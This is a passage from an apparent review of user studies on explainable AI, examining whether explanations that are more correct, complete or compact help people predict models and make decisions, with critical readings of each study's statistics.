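Baer and colleagues read their results as a threshold. On this view, accuracy drops somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, and explanations that are worse still do no further harm. The evidence for the second half of that claim is weak, because the 70% group was already close to guessing. Its average and spread imply a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 58%, and those of the 55% group imply 49% to 56%. Even people who guess on all 20 trials will get different scores by luck, with a standard deviation of

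√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11.

The standard deviations in these two groups were 0.13 at both levels, to two decimals. Most of the scores could be guesses.

The 55% group would have had to score about 44% to lose another 10 points, and nothing in the task would make people do that much worse than chance. The non-inferiority test was therefore almost certain to rule out such a loss. Accuracy may have stayed flat between the 70% and 55% groups only because it had no room left to fall.

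A steady decline in accuracy would produce similar numbers. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points from 100% to 85% correctness and by 8.1 points from 85% to 70%. At that rate, the 55% group would have scored about 47%. That is below chance, so the decline would have to level off there even if every loss of correctness did equal harm. The absence of high scorers doesn't rule out a steady decline either. It suggests that each person either works out the rule or doesn't, but the share who do could still shrink gradually as the heatmaps get worse.

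Because the experiment also had no group without a heatmap, Baer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the 70% and 55% heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. The difference matters to developers because a distracting explanation is worse than none, not just a waste of the reader's time.

Participants trained and took the test with heatmaps of the same quality, so the result doesn't separate harm to learning the rule from harm to applying it. At 70% correctness, the highlight still covers 21 of the 30 deciding points, and someone who already knew to look for a peak or valley might well find it from those. Bad heatmaps may mostly prevent people from learning the rule, in which case an experienced user could cope with explanations that a beginner couldn't use.

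Every heatmap in a group was also off by the same amount. A real method that averages 85% might be exactly right on most inputs and useless on a few, and people might learn the rule from the correct explanations. Average scores do not distinguish between these patterns of error.

Finally, the simulated AI always followed the true rule, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. Real models can rely on the wrong thing, like the classifier that recognizes a car partly by the road under it. The experiment tested whether correct explanations help people learn how a model works when it follows the right rule, but not whether they help people notice when a model doesn't. Baer and colleagues propose testing this by varying the AI's correctness and the explanation's correctness separately.

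### Explanations that are plainly wrong

Three earlier experiments compared correct explanations with plainly incorrect ones. Participants made decisions with an AI's advice, and the researchers measured the quality of those decisions rather than how well people could predict the model. The researchers also used "incorrect" differently, to mean that an explanation did not fit the AI's answer or the facts of the case. They did not measure whether the explanation reflected what drove a model's output.

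Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds from photographs. A test of bird knowledge divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each participant named the species in 12 photographs, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation. The AI's answer was right for six photographs, and the explanation was right for six. The set included all four combinations of right or wrong answers with right or wrong explanations.

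Some participants got a sentence describing the bird, which counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named. Others got the three most similar pictures from the training data, which counted as correct if all three showed that species. In one case, the AI correctly recognized a Nashville warbler, but the three pictures showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. These pictures may still reflect what the model treated as similar, so an explanation that counted as incorrect here could be correct in the sense that explanation-quality scores are meant to measure.

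Non-experts were less accurate when the explanations were incorrect. With sentences, their final accuracy was 42.9%, compared with 48.8% when the explanations were correct. With pictures, it was 36.7%, compared with 49.3%, a gap of about three-quarters of one bird out of six. Morrison and colleagues did not test either gap for significance. They did find that non-experts who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one more often when the pictures were correct (a difference of 26 percentage points, p = .01). With sentences, the difference was only 3 points and could easily be due to chance.

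Correct pictures could mislead experts. When experts were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time after seeing incorrect pictures but only 29% of the time after seeing correct ones. Three matching pictures of the wrong species look like good evidence for that species, while a mixed set raises doubts. So greater correctness in this sense increased overreliance. This is consistent with the theory of Chen and colleagues, in which an explanation computed from a model cannot by itself reveal that the model is wrong.

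*Imperfections of XAI*, a later paper by the same team (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues), also has 136 participants. It probably uses the same data, so it should not count as a replication.

### Wrong explanations for right answers

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) varied whether the explanations were correct while keeping the advice always right. They divided 160 people into four groups of 40 and asked them to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The incorrect ones mentioned things visible in the photograph but attributed another style's features to the building. Participants classified 12 buildings with their group's support and then six without any. Afterwards they described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

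| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy later, unaided | Grade for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

With support, people who got incorrect explanations scored 6.5 points lower than people who got correct ones, a gap of about half a standard deviation (p = .021). But they did not do significantly worse than people who saw the AI's answer alone (p = .293). On these figures, most of the gap comes from the benefit of correct explanations and the rest from the harm of incorrect ones, although the researchers did not test whether people did better with correct explanations than with none.

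It is also unclear what the gap means for users. The AI was always right in this part of the experiment, so participants' accuracy was the same as their agreement with the AI. The incorrect explanations made some people doubt good advice, but the same doubt might have protected them if the AI had been wrong.

The unaided results are a better measure of what people learned. The main test does not support the abstract's claim that incorrect explanations impaired people's later ability to do the task. The gap of 9.2 points between the groups given correct and incorrect explanations, roughly half a building out of six, could be chance (p = .085), and Spitzer and colleagues say in their results that the hypothesis lacks support. They also point to how much performance dropped once the AI's help ended. Compared with the group that never had help, the extra drop was 13.1 points after incorrect explanations,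 nearly the same as the 12.9 points after answers with no explanation. The clearest sign of lasting harm is that the group given incorrect explanations got lower grades on their written descriptions than the group that saw only answers (p = .046).

In *Explanations considered harmful* (2024), Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles in a mock-up of ChatGPT, with answers and explanations that the researchers had prepared. Thirteen answers were right, seven with a good explanation and six with a misleading one that led to the right answer for an irrelevant reason. For example, the odd word out in one puzzle was "flowers" because all the other words were names of flowers, but the explanation was that the others were colors.

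When the AI's answer was right, students solved far more puzzles with good explanations than with misleading ones (p < .001, standardized effect size 0.51). A randomly chosen accuracy score from the good-explanation condition had a 79% chance of being higher than one from the misleading-explanation condition. Students were about equally confident in both conditions, which suggests that many did not notice that the misleading explanations were misleading.

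The effect is large, but the experiment was small, and the two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles, which could account for some of the difference. Cabitza and colleagues argue that the true effect may be larger, because the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier. But the puzzles may also have differed in other ways, such as how easily a student could check the answer. Swapping the explanations between puzzles for half of the students would have controlled for both difficulty and these other differences.

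### Whether good explanations help as much as bad ones hurt

Comparing correct with incorrect explanations doesn't show whether either is better than none. *Don't Be Fooled* also tested people without explanations, as did the older *Can You Explain That?* (2019), which had a different result. In the 2019 experiment, people played a game where they picked out a secret image with help from an AI that answered questions about it. Incorrect explanations hurt their performance, while correct ones generally didn't improve it compared with games without explanations. But when most of the AI's answers were wrong, a few correct explanations helped players, apparently because they could tell which answers to believe.

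In that game, other people rated the explanations separately, and the researchers compared games by rating instead of controlling which explanations were correct. A confusing image could lead to both bad explanations and lost games, so the explanations may not have caused all of the harm. The architecture experiment is stronger evidence because it assigned explanations at random. Incorrect explanations there did not significantly lower accuracy compared with the AI's answers alone, but they did lead to worse descriptions of the styles.

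A study that averages over good and bad explanations can also miss their effects. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) compared an AI that highlighted faults in images with one that gave no explanation. Overall, the highlights made no significant difference to performance (p = .681), but their effect depended on whether the AI and its highlights were accurate (p < .001).

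### Correctness and trust

Several researchers have measured trust instead of performance. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert had people decide whether tweets were fit to publish, with help from AIs that varied in accuracy and explanations that varied in correctness. According to later papers, people lost trust when the explanations were unfaithful. Morrison and colleagues link this effect to a model that was about 75% accurate.

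A small follow-up, *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, did not find the effect. Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked 30 people to predict students' grades with explanations from LIME and SHAP. The researchers edited the explanations to match each feature's true importance or to depart from it substantially. Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions, or between either version and no explanation.

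Their other measure, behavior-based trust, is the share of appropriate decisions, so it is closer to user benefit. People made better decisions with either version than with no explanation, but the more faithful version had no advantage over the other. That seems to contradict the time series experiment, but this test is weak evidence. Each person saw each kind of explanation only twice, and the instructions told them to use the true feature importances as well, which could have made up for a bad explanation.

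Trust also barely changed in the architecture experiment. On a scale up to 100%, trust in AI averaged 48.8% among people given correct explanations and 47.1% among those given incorrect ones. If people trust misleading explanations about as much as good ones, their trust does little to protect them from the bad ones. A loss of trust would not necessarily be harmful either, since it may be sensible to distrust an AI that gives nonsensical reasons.

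In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues studied explanations that sound plausible but don't reflect the model, which is close to what a low correctness score is meant to detect. Participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and tended to follow their own intuition. But the study compared these explanations with no explanation, so it can't show what a faithful one would have added.

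### From wrong explanations to slightly worse scores

An experiment that compares only right and wrong explanations can't show how the effect changes between those two extremes. The 6.5-point gap in the architecture experiment could grow steadily as explanations get worse, or it could appear all at once when a reader notices that an explanation makes no sense. In the second case, slightly improving an explanation that already makes sense would have no effect.

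Whether people notice the errors probably plays a part. Three pictures of three different birds look wrong to anyone who compares them, and participants in the architecture experiment could check what they had read by opening a description of each style. But when two saliency maps have nearly equal deletion scores, someone who sees only one can't tell that the other is slightly more correct.

These experiments also test different errors from the ones that correctness scores measure. If a network recognizes Art Nouveau buildings by the trees in front of them, an explanation that highlights the trees would get a good deletion score. But it would count as incorrect in the architecture experiment, because trees are not a feature of the style. Experiments on this kind of error can't show how much a better deletion score helps users.

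The time series experiment comes closer because it varied correctness in steps, but each step was 15 percentage points or more. If the estimated loss between 100% and 85% is real and evenly spread, a two-point drop in correctness would lead a user to get about one more prediction in 100 wrong. RISE and LIME differ by 0.014 on the deletion score. There is no agreed way to convert that difference into points of overlap, and Baer and colleagues say it is unclear where current methods would fall on their scale.

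## Experiments that vary how long and how complete an explanation is

Baer and colleagues could vary correctness alone by sliding a highlight along a curve. Completeness and compactness are harder to vary separately because a more complete explanation is usually longer, so most experiments have focused on one of the two.

### More complete explanations of a music recommender

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, built a system that recommended songs in two steps. Each participant named five artists. The system searched about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched that list, and picked other artists those users played. It then chose songs by those artists using 100 decision trees, which are small flowcharts of questions about features such as tempo and loudness.

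Seventeen people each listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and said after each song why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers varied how truthful the explanations were, which is close to correctness. The most truthful version showed a sample of the system's actual decision trees, the middle version showed one tree trained to imitate them, and the least truthful showed a tree with a single feature.

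The explanations also varied in how much of the system they described. Everyone got a sheet about the song, a list of the features the system used, and at least five of the 15 similar listeners. More complete versions added the system's confidence in each song and showed more of these listeners. The most complete versions also included a flowchart of the whole process.

Four people got explanations that were highly truthful and complete, four got truthful but incomplete ones, four got complete but untruthful ones, and five got ones that were moderately truthful and complete. Each person's score was the number of correct statements they made about the system minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

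The group with the most truthful and most complete explanations had three of the four best scores. The group that saw the same trees with less complete explanations was among the worst. Most of the medium group also scored poorly, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected it to do best. People in the two high-completeness groups averaged 5.5 correct and 4.6 incorrect mentions of song features, compared with 4.3 correct and 6.3 incorrect in the other two groups. Not every addition to the explanations helped. Half of the people who referred to the flowchart described the process correctly, but only two people ever mentioned the system's confidence.

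Kulesza and colleagues call their study qualitative and report no significance tests. With four people in each group, a standard two-sided rank test gives p = .029 if everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other, and p = .057 if a single pair is out of order. Differences as uneven as these could easily be due to chance. The scoring also favored completeness, because people got credit for describing how the system chose artists, which the flowchart showed them.

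The study also doesn't test completeness as explanation scores measure it. The sheet about each song was equally complete in every group, so the result doesn't show whether listing more of the features behind an output helps. The single-feature tree, which Kulesza and colleagues classed as untruthful, would have the lowest coverage score. The people who saw it gave the three lowest trust ratings, and one couldn't understand why the system kept mentioning loudness. The study is good evidence that people can miss a whole step of a system if nobody describes it to them, but its sample is too small to support a general rule that fuller explanations work better.

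### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested compactness in a much larger series of experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight. They saw either the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, or only its prediction. The researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions matched on all the apartments they compared, and every participant could see all eight features of each apartment.

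Both lists of weights were correct and complete, so the two groups who saw them differed only in how much they had to read. But the shorter list described a simpler model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an explanation gets shorter by leaving out part of what the model uses.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at it, u the participant's own estimate and a the actual price, the three outcomes are

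error in predicting the model = |m − g|,

distance from the model = |m − u|,

error in the final estimate = |a − u|.

The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages for ten ordinary apartments:

| What participants saw | Error in predicting the model | Distance from the model | Error in the final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
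| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | n/a | n/a | $331,000 |

People who saw two weights were much better than the other groups at predicting the model (p < .001). People who saw eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw none.

This advantage didn't carry over to the estimates. The researchers had expected people to follow the short, visible model more closely than the long, hidden one, but found no significant difference (p = .5). Following the model would have helped, since it was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments. The final errors of the four groups with a model did not differ significantly either (p = .06). A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices at a tenth of the originals, had similar results, except that the final errors did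 differ significantly. The group that saw eight weights did worst, but the largest gap was only about 3% of the average price.

### Catching the model's mistakes

The last apartment in both experiments was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who didn't (p = .003 in the first experiment, p < .001 in the second). On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups stayed about equally close to the model, but people who saw the weights still made less accurate estimates.

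Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the unusual layout. In a third experiment, 999 people estimated every price before they saw the model, which made them look at each apartment first. The disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only two-feature models. Without a warning, people who saw the weights once again did worse on the unusual apartments than people who didn't. When a message pointed out the unusual layout, the two groups did not differ significantly.

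The researchers attribute the harm to information overload. The results fit that explanation but do not establish it, because a message pointing out the problem should help whatever caused people to miss it. Some people may have looked at the layout and trusted the weights anyway. The fourth experiment also found the harm when only two weights were shown, and the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on catching mistakes. A shorter explanation therefore made the model easier to predict without making its errors easier to catch. The evidence comes from lay participants and only a handful of odd apartments, and experts who know the market might notice a strange layout unprompted.

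### Which kinds of length slow people down

Counting features treats every item in an explanation as equally hard to read. Two studies of rule lists tested this assumption. In Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, people read rules about an alien's tastes or medical treatment, such as which foods it wants on a rainy weekend. Participants then checked whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. The researchers wrote the rules themselves and used aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

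Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the design with two more tasks, in which participants made a recommendation from the rules and said whether a change to the alien's situation would change the answer. The studies recruited 600 and 900 people. Both varied the number of lines, the number of items in each rule's conclusion, the number of new concepts (such as a rule that defines "windy" for use in later rules) and how often the same condition appeared.

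The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues: food / medicine | Lage and colleagues: food / medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more item in each conclusion | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
| Concept written into the rules instead of defined separately | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
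| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |

New concepts had a significant effect in both versions of both studies. In the later study, going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The later study's paper is inconsistent about the effect of lines. Its text describes the effect as significant only for food, but its table gives a much smaller p-value for medicine than for food. Repetition had little effect, although designers of rule lists often try to avoid it.

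People were faster when each rule included the definition of any concept it used, which surprised the researchers. Defining a concept once makes the later rules shorter, but readers have to find the definition and apply it. A compactness score that is higher for shorter rules would be higher for the version that took people longer to use.

Extra complexity rarely reduced accuracy. Lage and colleagues found that none of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues found that longer lists made people less accurate in the medicine version (p < .001), but more new concepts made them more accurate (p < .001), possibly because harder rules made people read more carefully. The later study did not replicate either result.

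Both studies were likely to miss drops in accuracy because participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and those who failed the practice questions were excluded, which left 367 of the 900 people in the later study. Accuracy was much lower in pilot tests with time limits. A doctor with two minutes per patient might make mistakes with explanations that only slowed these participants down.

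### When an explanation is too short

People can also do worse with explanations that are very short. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) reports an experiment in which people read extracts of different lengths from movie reviews and predicted whether a model had labeled each review positive or negative. A compactness score would have ranked the shortest extracts, which contained 10% of the text, first, but people's accuracy with them was 0.61, no better than the 0.63 with random words. Performance improved little once the extracts reached about 40% of the text.

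The best length probably depends on the material. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites an earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate when each explanation had at most eight concepts. The 2026 paper counts how many of its own explanations stay within that limit and treats the result as a sign that they suit people. But a limit found for one kind of explanation may not hold for another, and an explanation within the limit can still name the wrong concepts.

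Other recent studies asked people what length they preferred. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants compared two explanations of a loan decision. One said that the applicant would have succeeded even if they had asked for $65,000, and the other added that this was because of a fair credit score. People chose the longer version as more useful 69% of the time. Responses were more mixed in *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small screens, where 24 participants liked the detail of longer, free-text explanations and 28 wanted more control over the length. Neither result shows that people understood more or made better decisions with the version they liked.

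### Smaller changes in counterfactual explanations

Researchers often assume that a counterfactual explanation is easier to understand if it changes fewer features. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), for example, makes this assumption for images. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested a related property, the total size of the change. A standard way to find the closest counterfactual x′ for an input x is to minimize

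ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x),

where h is the model and y′ the output that the user wants. The first term is large if the model's output for x′ is far from y′. The second is large if x′ is far from the original input, and C sets how much that matters. The result can be an unrealistic input, so some methods also require x′ to be plausible. In this experiment, a plausible counterfactual had to be an example from the training data.

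Participants played a game in which they fed aliens with five kinds of plant, and the number of aliens grew or shrank according to a model's output. Plant 2 made the aliens multiply, but only alongside the right amount of plant 4 or plant 5. Participants had 12 rounds to discover this. After every second round, they saw choices that would have worked better. One group got the closest counterfactuals and the other got plausible ones.

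Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more, but the closest ones did. The two groups did not differ significantly over the whole game (p = .112), but the group with the closest counterfactuals had more aliens in the last two rounds (standardized differences of 0.69 and 1.10). The game multiplies the number of aliens by a growth factor each round, so small early advantages grow. The late gap may overstate how much better that group understood the rule by then.

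The group that did better in the game was no better at identifying which plants were relevant. Its members classified an average of 2.9 of the five plants correctly, compared with 3.2 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups also rated the explanations as similarly useful. Kuhl and colleagues excluded 26 of their 100 participants for reasons such as inattention and say that the result needs a larger replication.

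This supports compactness only indirectly. A close counterfactual can change one plant by a few leaves or every plant by one leaf, and the number of changed features would be very different in the two cases. The groups also differed in whether their examples came from the training data, so closeness may not fully explain the gap.

### Shorter against fuller, and the effect on decisions

Whether brevity and completeness conflict depends on what the extra material tells the reader. In the music study, the flowchart described a step that people might otherwise have missed. In the rule lists, many of the added lines had nothing to do with the alien in question, so people spent time reading them for no benefit. In the invented three-feature model, an extra highlight could help or hurt. Of these experiments, the movie-review study comes closest to a direct test, because it varied how much of the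 same kind of text people saw. Longer extracts were better up to a point.

The apartment experiments are the most informative about decisions because they measured both how well people predicted the model and how well they did the task. Among people who saw the weights, the error in predicting the model was about half as large with two features as with eight, but the error in their final estimates was only 6% smaller. One likely reason is that participants saw the model's prediction before they gave their own estimate, so being able to predict it no longer helped much. To estimate prices well, they also needed knowledge of their own, as the theory of Chen and colleagues predicts, such as that three bathrooms in a small one-bedroom apartment are not worth a million dollars.

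The other experiments can't show whether understanding a model better leads to better decisions, because their right answers came from the model itself. The rule lists defined what counted as correct, and the model determined when the aliens multiplied. Someone who understood the model better was bound to do better at the task, as in the time series experiment on correctness.

Detailed explanations may also do harm when the model is wrong. Lage and colleagues describe a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to overreliance. Short or missing explanations avoided the overreliance but reduced trust.

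One pilot result suggests that a short explanation can change people's own judgments. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people who had seen the two-feature model with its weights made first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, even though they had not yet seen those predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the weights. That should make people more accurate on ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than they were, but they would repeat the model's mistake on an apartment with too many bathrooms.

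## Comparisons of image explanation methods on scores and on user performance

Most of the experiments on correctness and length used explanations that researchers had written or altered. In other studies, researchers run several existing explanation methods on the same model, compute an explanation score for each one, and measure how well people do a task with each method's explanations. If better-scoring explanations help people more, the methods should rank in about the same order on the score as on the task. Some researchers also check whether people do better on the images where a single method's explanations score higher.

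The main evidence comes from four studies of saliency maps. None found a correctness score that reliably predicted how well people did, although two found some positive associations.

### Recognizing an image from the pixels a method keeps

In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) asked 62 crowd workers whether faces in photographs were happy or angry. The researchers first showed only the 5% of pixels that an explanation method ranked as most important to an emotion-recognition model, then revealed more in nine steps, until 60% were visible. At each step, the workers could answer "happy", "angry" or "I don't know".

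Biessmann and Refiano compared the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. The plain gradient measures how much the model's output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Guided backpropagation is a variant that keeps only the positive signals and tends to trace edges. For the computed score, Biessmann and Refiano gave the same partly hidden photographs to the model and measured how well it still recognized the emotion.

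People were most accurate with guided backpropagation, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and then the plain gradient. The gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible and disappeared above 45%, where everyone could recognize the emotion. Response times also rose slightly at around 15%, where the task took the most thought. The model's results showed no clear ranking. For most mask sizes, the three methods did not differ significantly, and the plain gradient sometimes came first.

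*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) is a short version of the paper and reports the same experiment, so it isn't a replication. Both versions compare rankings and give no correlation coefficient.

The weak point is the model, which was right about 59% of the time on the 114 happy and angry faces in the dataset, while always answering "happy" would have been right 61% of the time. A model that barely recognizes the emotions is unlikely to do much better with one set of pixels than another, which may be why the score failed to rank the methods. The task also measured whether people could recognize the emotion in a face rather than whether they understood the model. A method that left the mouth visible would do well even if the model did not use the mouth.

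Biessmann and Refiano report that people gave the model's wrong answers more often with guided backpropagation, and they take this as a sign that clear explanations lead people to copy errors. But the screen showed only the masked face and the answer buttons, not the model's answer. People also chose "I don't know" less often with this method, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, used a similar task and found partial agreement between people and a model. They kept only the 5% of each image that Grad-CAM or another method, XRAI, rated most important. People did better with XRAI on pictures of objects and better with Grad-CAM on landscapes and indoor scenes. The model showed the same pattern for objects and landscapes. Its top five guesses included the right label for 50% of objects with XRAI and 30% with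 Grad-CAM, and for no landscapes with XRAI and 15% with Grad-CAM. These percentages come from only 20 images of each type. The model recognized no indoor scenes from such small pieces, and with larger pieces it did better on them with XRAI, unlike the people.

Müller and colleagues also tested pieces that other people had chosen, either by looking at them or by drawing around them. Participants did about equally well with both. For objects, the model's top five guesses included the right label 80% of the time with the drawn pieces but only 35% with the gaze-based pieces, which were often scattered blobs. The scatter apparently hurt the model's accuracy, though people could ignore it. A score based on a model's response to masked images can therefore penalize a map for something that doesn't bother people.

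### Judging whether the AI is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), chose a task closer to real use. They showed 320 lay participants photographs labelled by an image classifier, ResNet-34, and asked whether each label was right. Half saw varied subjects from ImageNet and half saw dog breeds. A third of the labels were correct, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes on photographs that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier.

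All five groups saw the classifier's confidence, and four also saw an explanation. One group got saliency maps from Grad-CAM, and another got them from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that maximize the model's confidence in the label. A third group got a placebo explanation, a map in which a program that doesn't use the classifier marked the most eye-catching object. The fourth got the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

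| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Placebo map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did about as well with a map that had nothing to do with the classifier as with the other two kinds of map, and the differences were not significant. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation than with no explanation.

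Nguyen and colleagues then computed three scores that compare the Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation maps with a box that people had drawn around the object. The scores were the pointing game, the overlap score, and a yes-or-no score that counted a map as correct if its own box overlapped the human one by more than half. The researchers correlated each score with people's accuracy, image by image. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were positive but small, at 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for overlap and 0.15 for the yes-or-no score. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between images. The other nine correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

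These figures probably understate any real relationship. Each method received only about two user answers per image, so accuracy on a single image depends largely on chance, which pushes correlations toward zero. But even the positive correlations may not show a benefit. Nguyen and colleagues computed them only for images that the classifier had labeled correctly, where the right answer was always "yes". A map that closely highlights the object might simply make people more willing to accept the label, which would hurt them when the label is wrong. The study also didn't include deletion or other scores that check a map against the model.

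A smaller test with 11 machine learning researchers compared only two kinds of explanation, Grad-CAM maps and similar photographs. The six who saw photographs were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. Because the test included only one saliency method, it can't show whether scores predict which maps help experts.

### Learning to predict the model

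Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding by forward simulation. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers and analyzed the answers of 723 who passed attention and comprehension checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's output and a saliency map, then predicted the output for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps during the test prevented them from giving away the answer.

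One group saw no maps at all, and its accuracy was the baseline. After K training images, a method's usefulness is

Utility-K = P(person trained with maps predicts f(x)) / P(person trained without maps predicts f(x)),

where f(x) is the model's output for a new image x. The overall Utility combines the values for K = 5, 10 and 15. A Utility of 1 means that the maps made no difference. In the first of three tasks, for example, people trained with Grad-CAM predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of outputs correctly in the three rounds, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people trained without maps. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average 1.34.

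In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of by the animal. In the second, the model sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, an ImageNet model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and the researchers balanced right and wrong outputs so that people couldn't do well just by knowing foxes.

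| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Non-informative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The control map highlighted whatever stands out in the image, regardless of the model. Colin and colleagues included it because a map might help just by making people pay more attention to the training images. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the control stayed close to 1. Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than no explanation, but the drops were small, and there was no drop for leaves.

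Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps in the task with huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no maps in the task with leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The plain gradient tied for last among the real methods on huskies and wolves, but tied for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect that its speckled maps hide a broad feature such as snow but suit fine details such as leaf veins. They also suspect that Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse for veins. If the best method depends on the task, no ranking by score can be right for every task.

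Correctness scores did not predict Utility. In the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores, and the overall relationship was weak and possibly negative. Deletion scores also did not explain why maps failed to help in the fox task. The insertion score and a third correctness score did not predict Utility any better. Colin and colleagues graph these relationships but do not give correlation coefficients.

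Two scores that relate to human perception did better. One estimates a map's visual complexity from how much it shrinks when compressed as a JPEG, since simpler images compress more. Simpler maps were clearly more useful in the husky task, but the results for the leaves task were inconclusive. The other score measures how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes look, using a formula that approximates human judgments of similarity. Maps were less useful when those areas looked more alike. In the published values for the six methods and three tasks, the correlation between similarity and usefulness is about −0.75.

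Much of that correlation comes from differences between the tasks. With every method, the highlighted areas looked more alike for the foxes than for the huskies and wolves. Within a task, the correlation was −0.97 for huskies and wolves, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes, each based on only six methods. The similarity score may therefore help a developer more in deciding whether saliency maps suit a task than in choosing which map to use.

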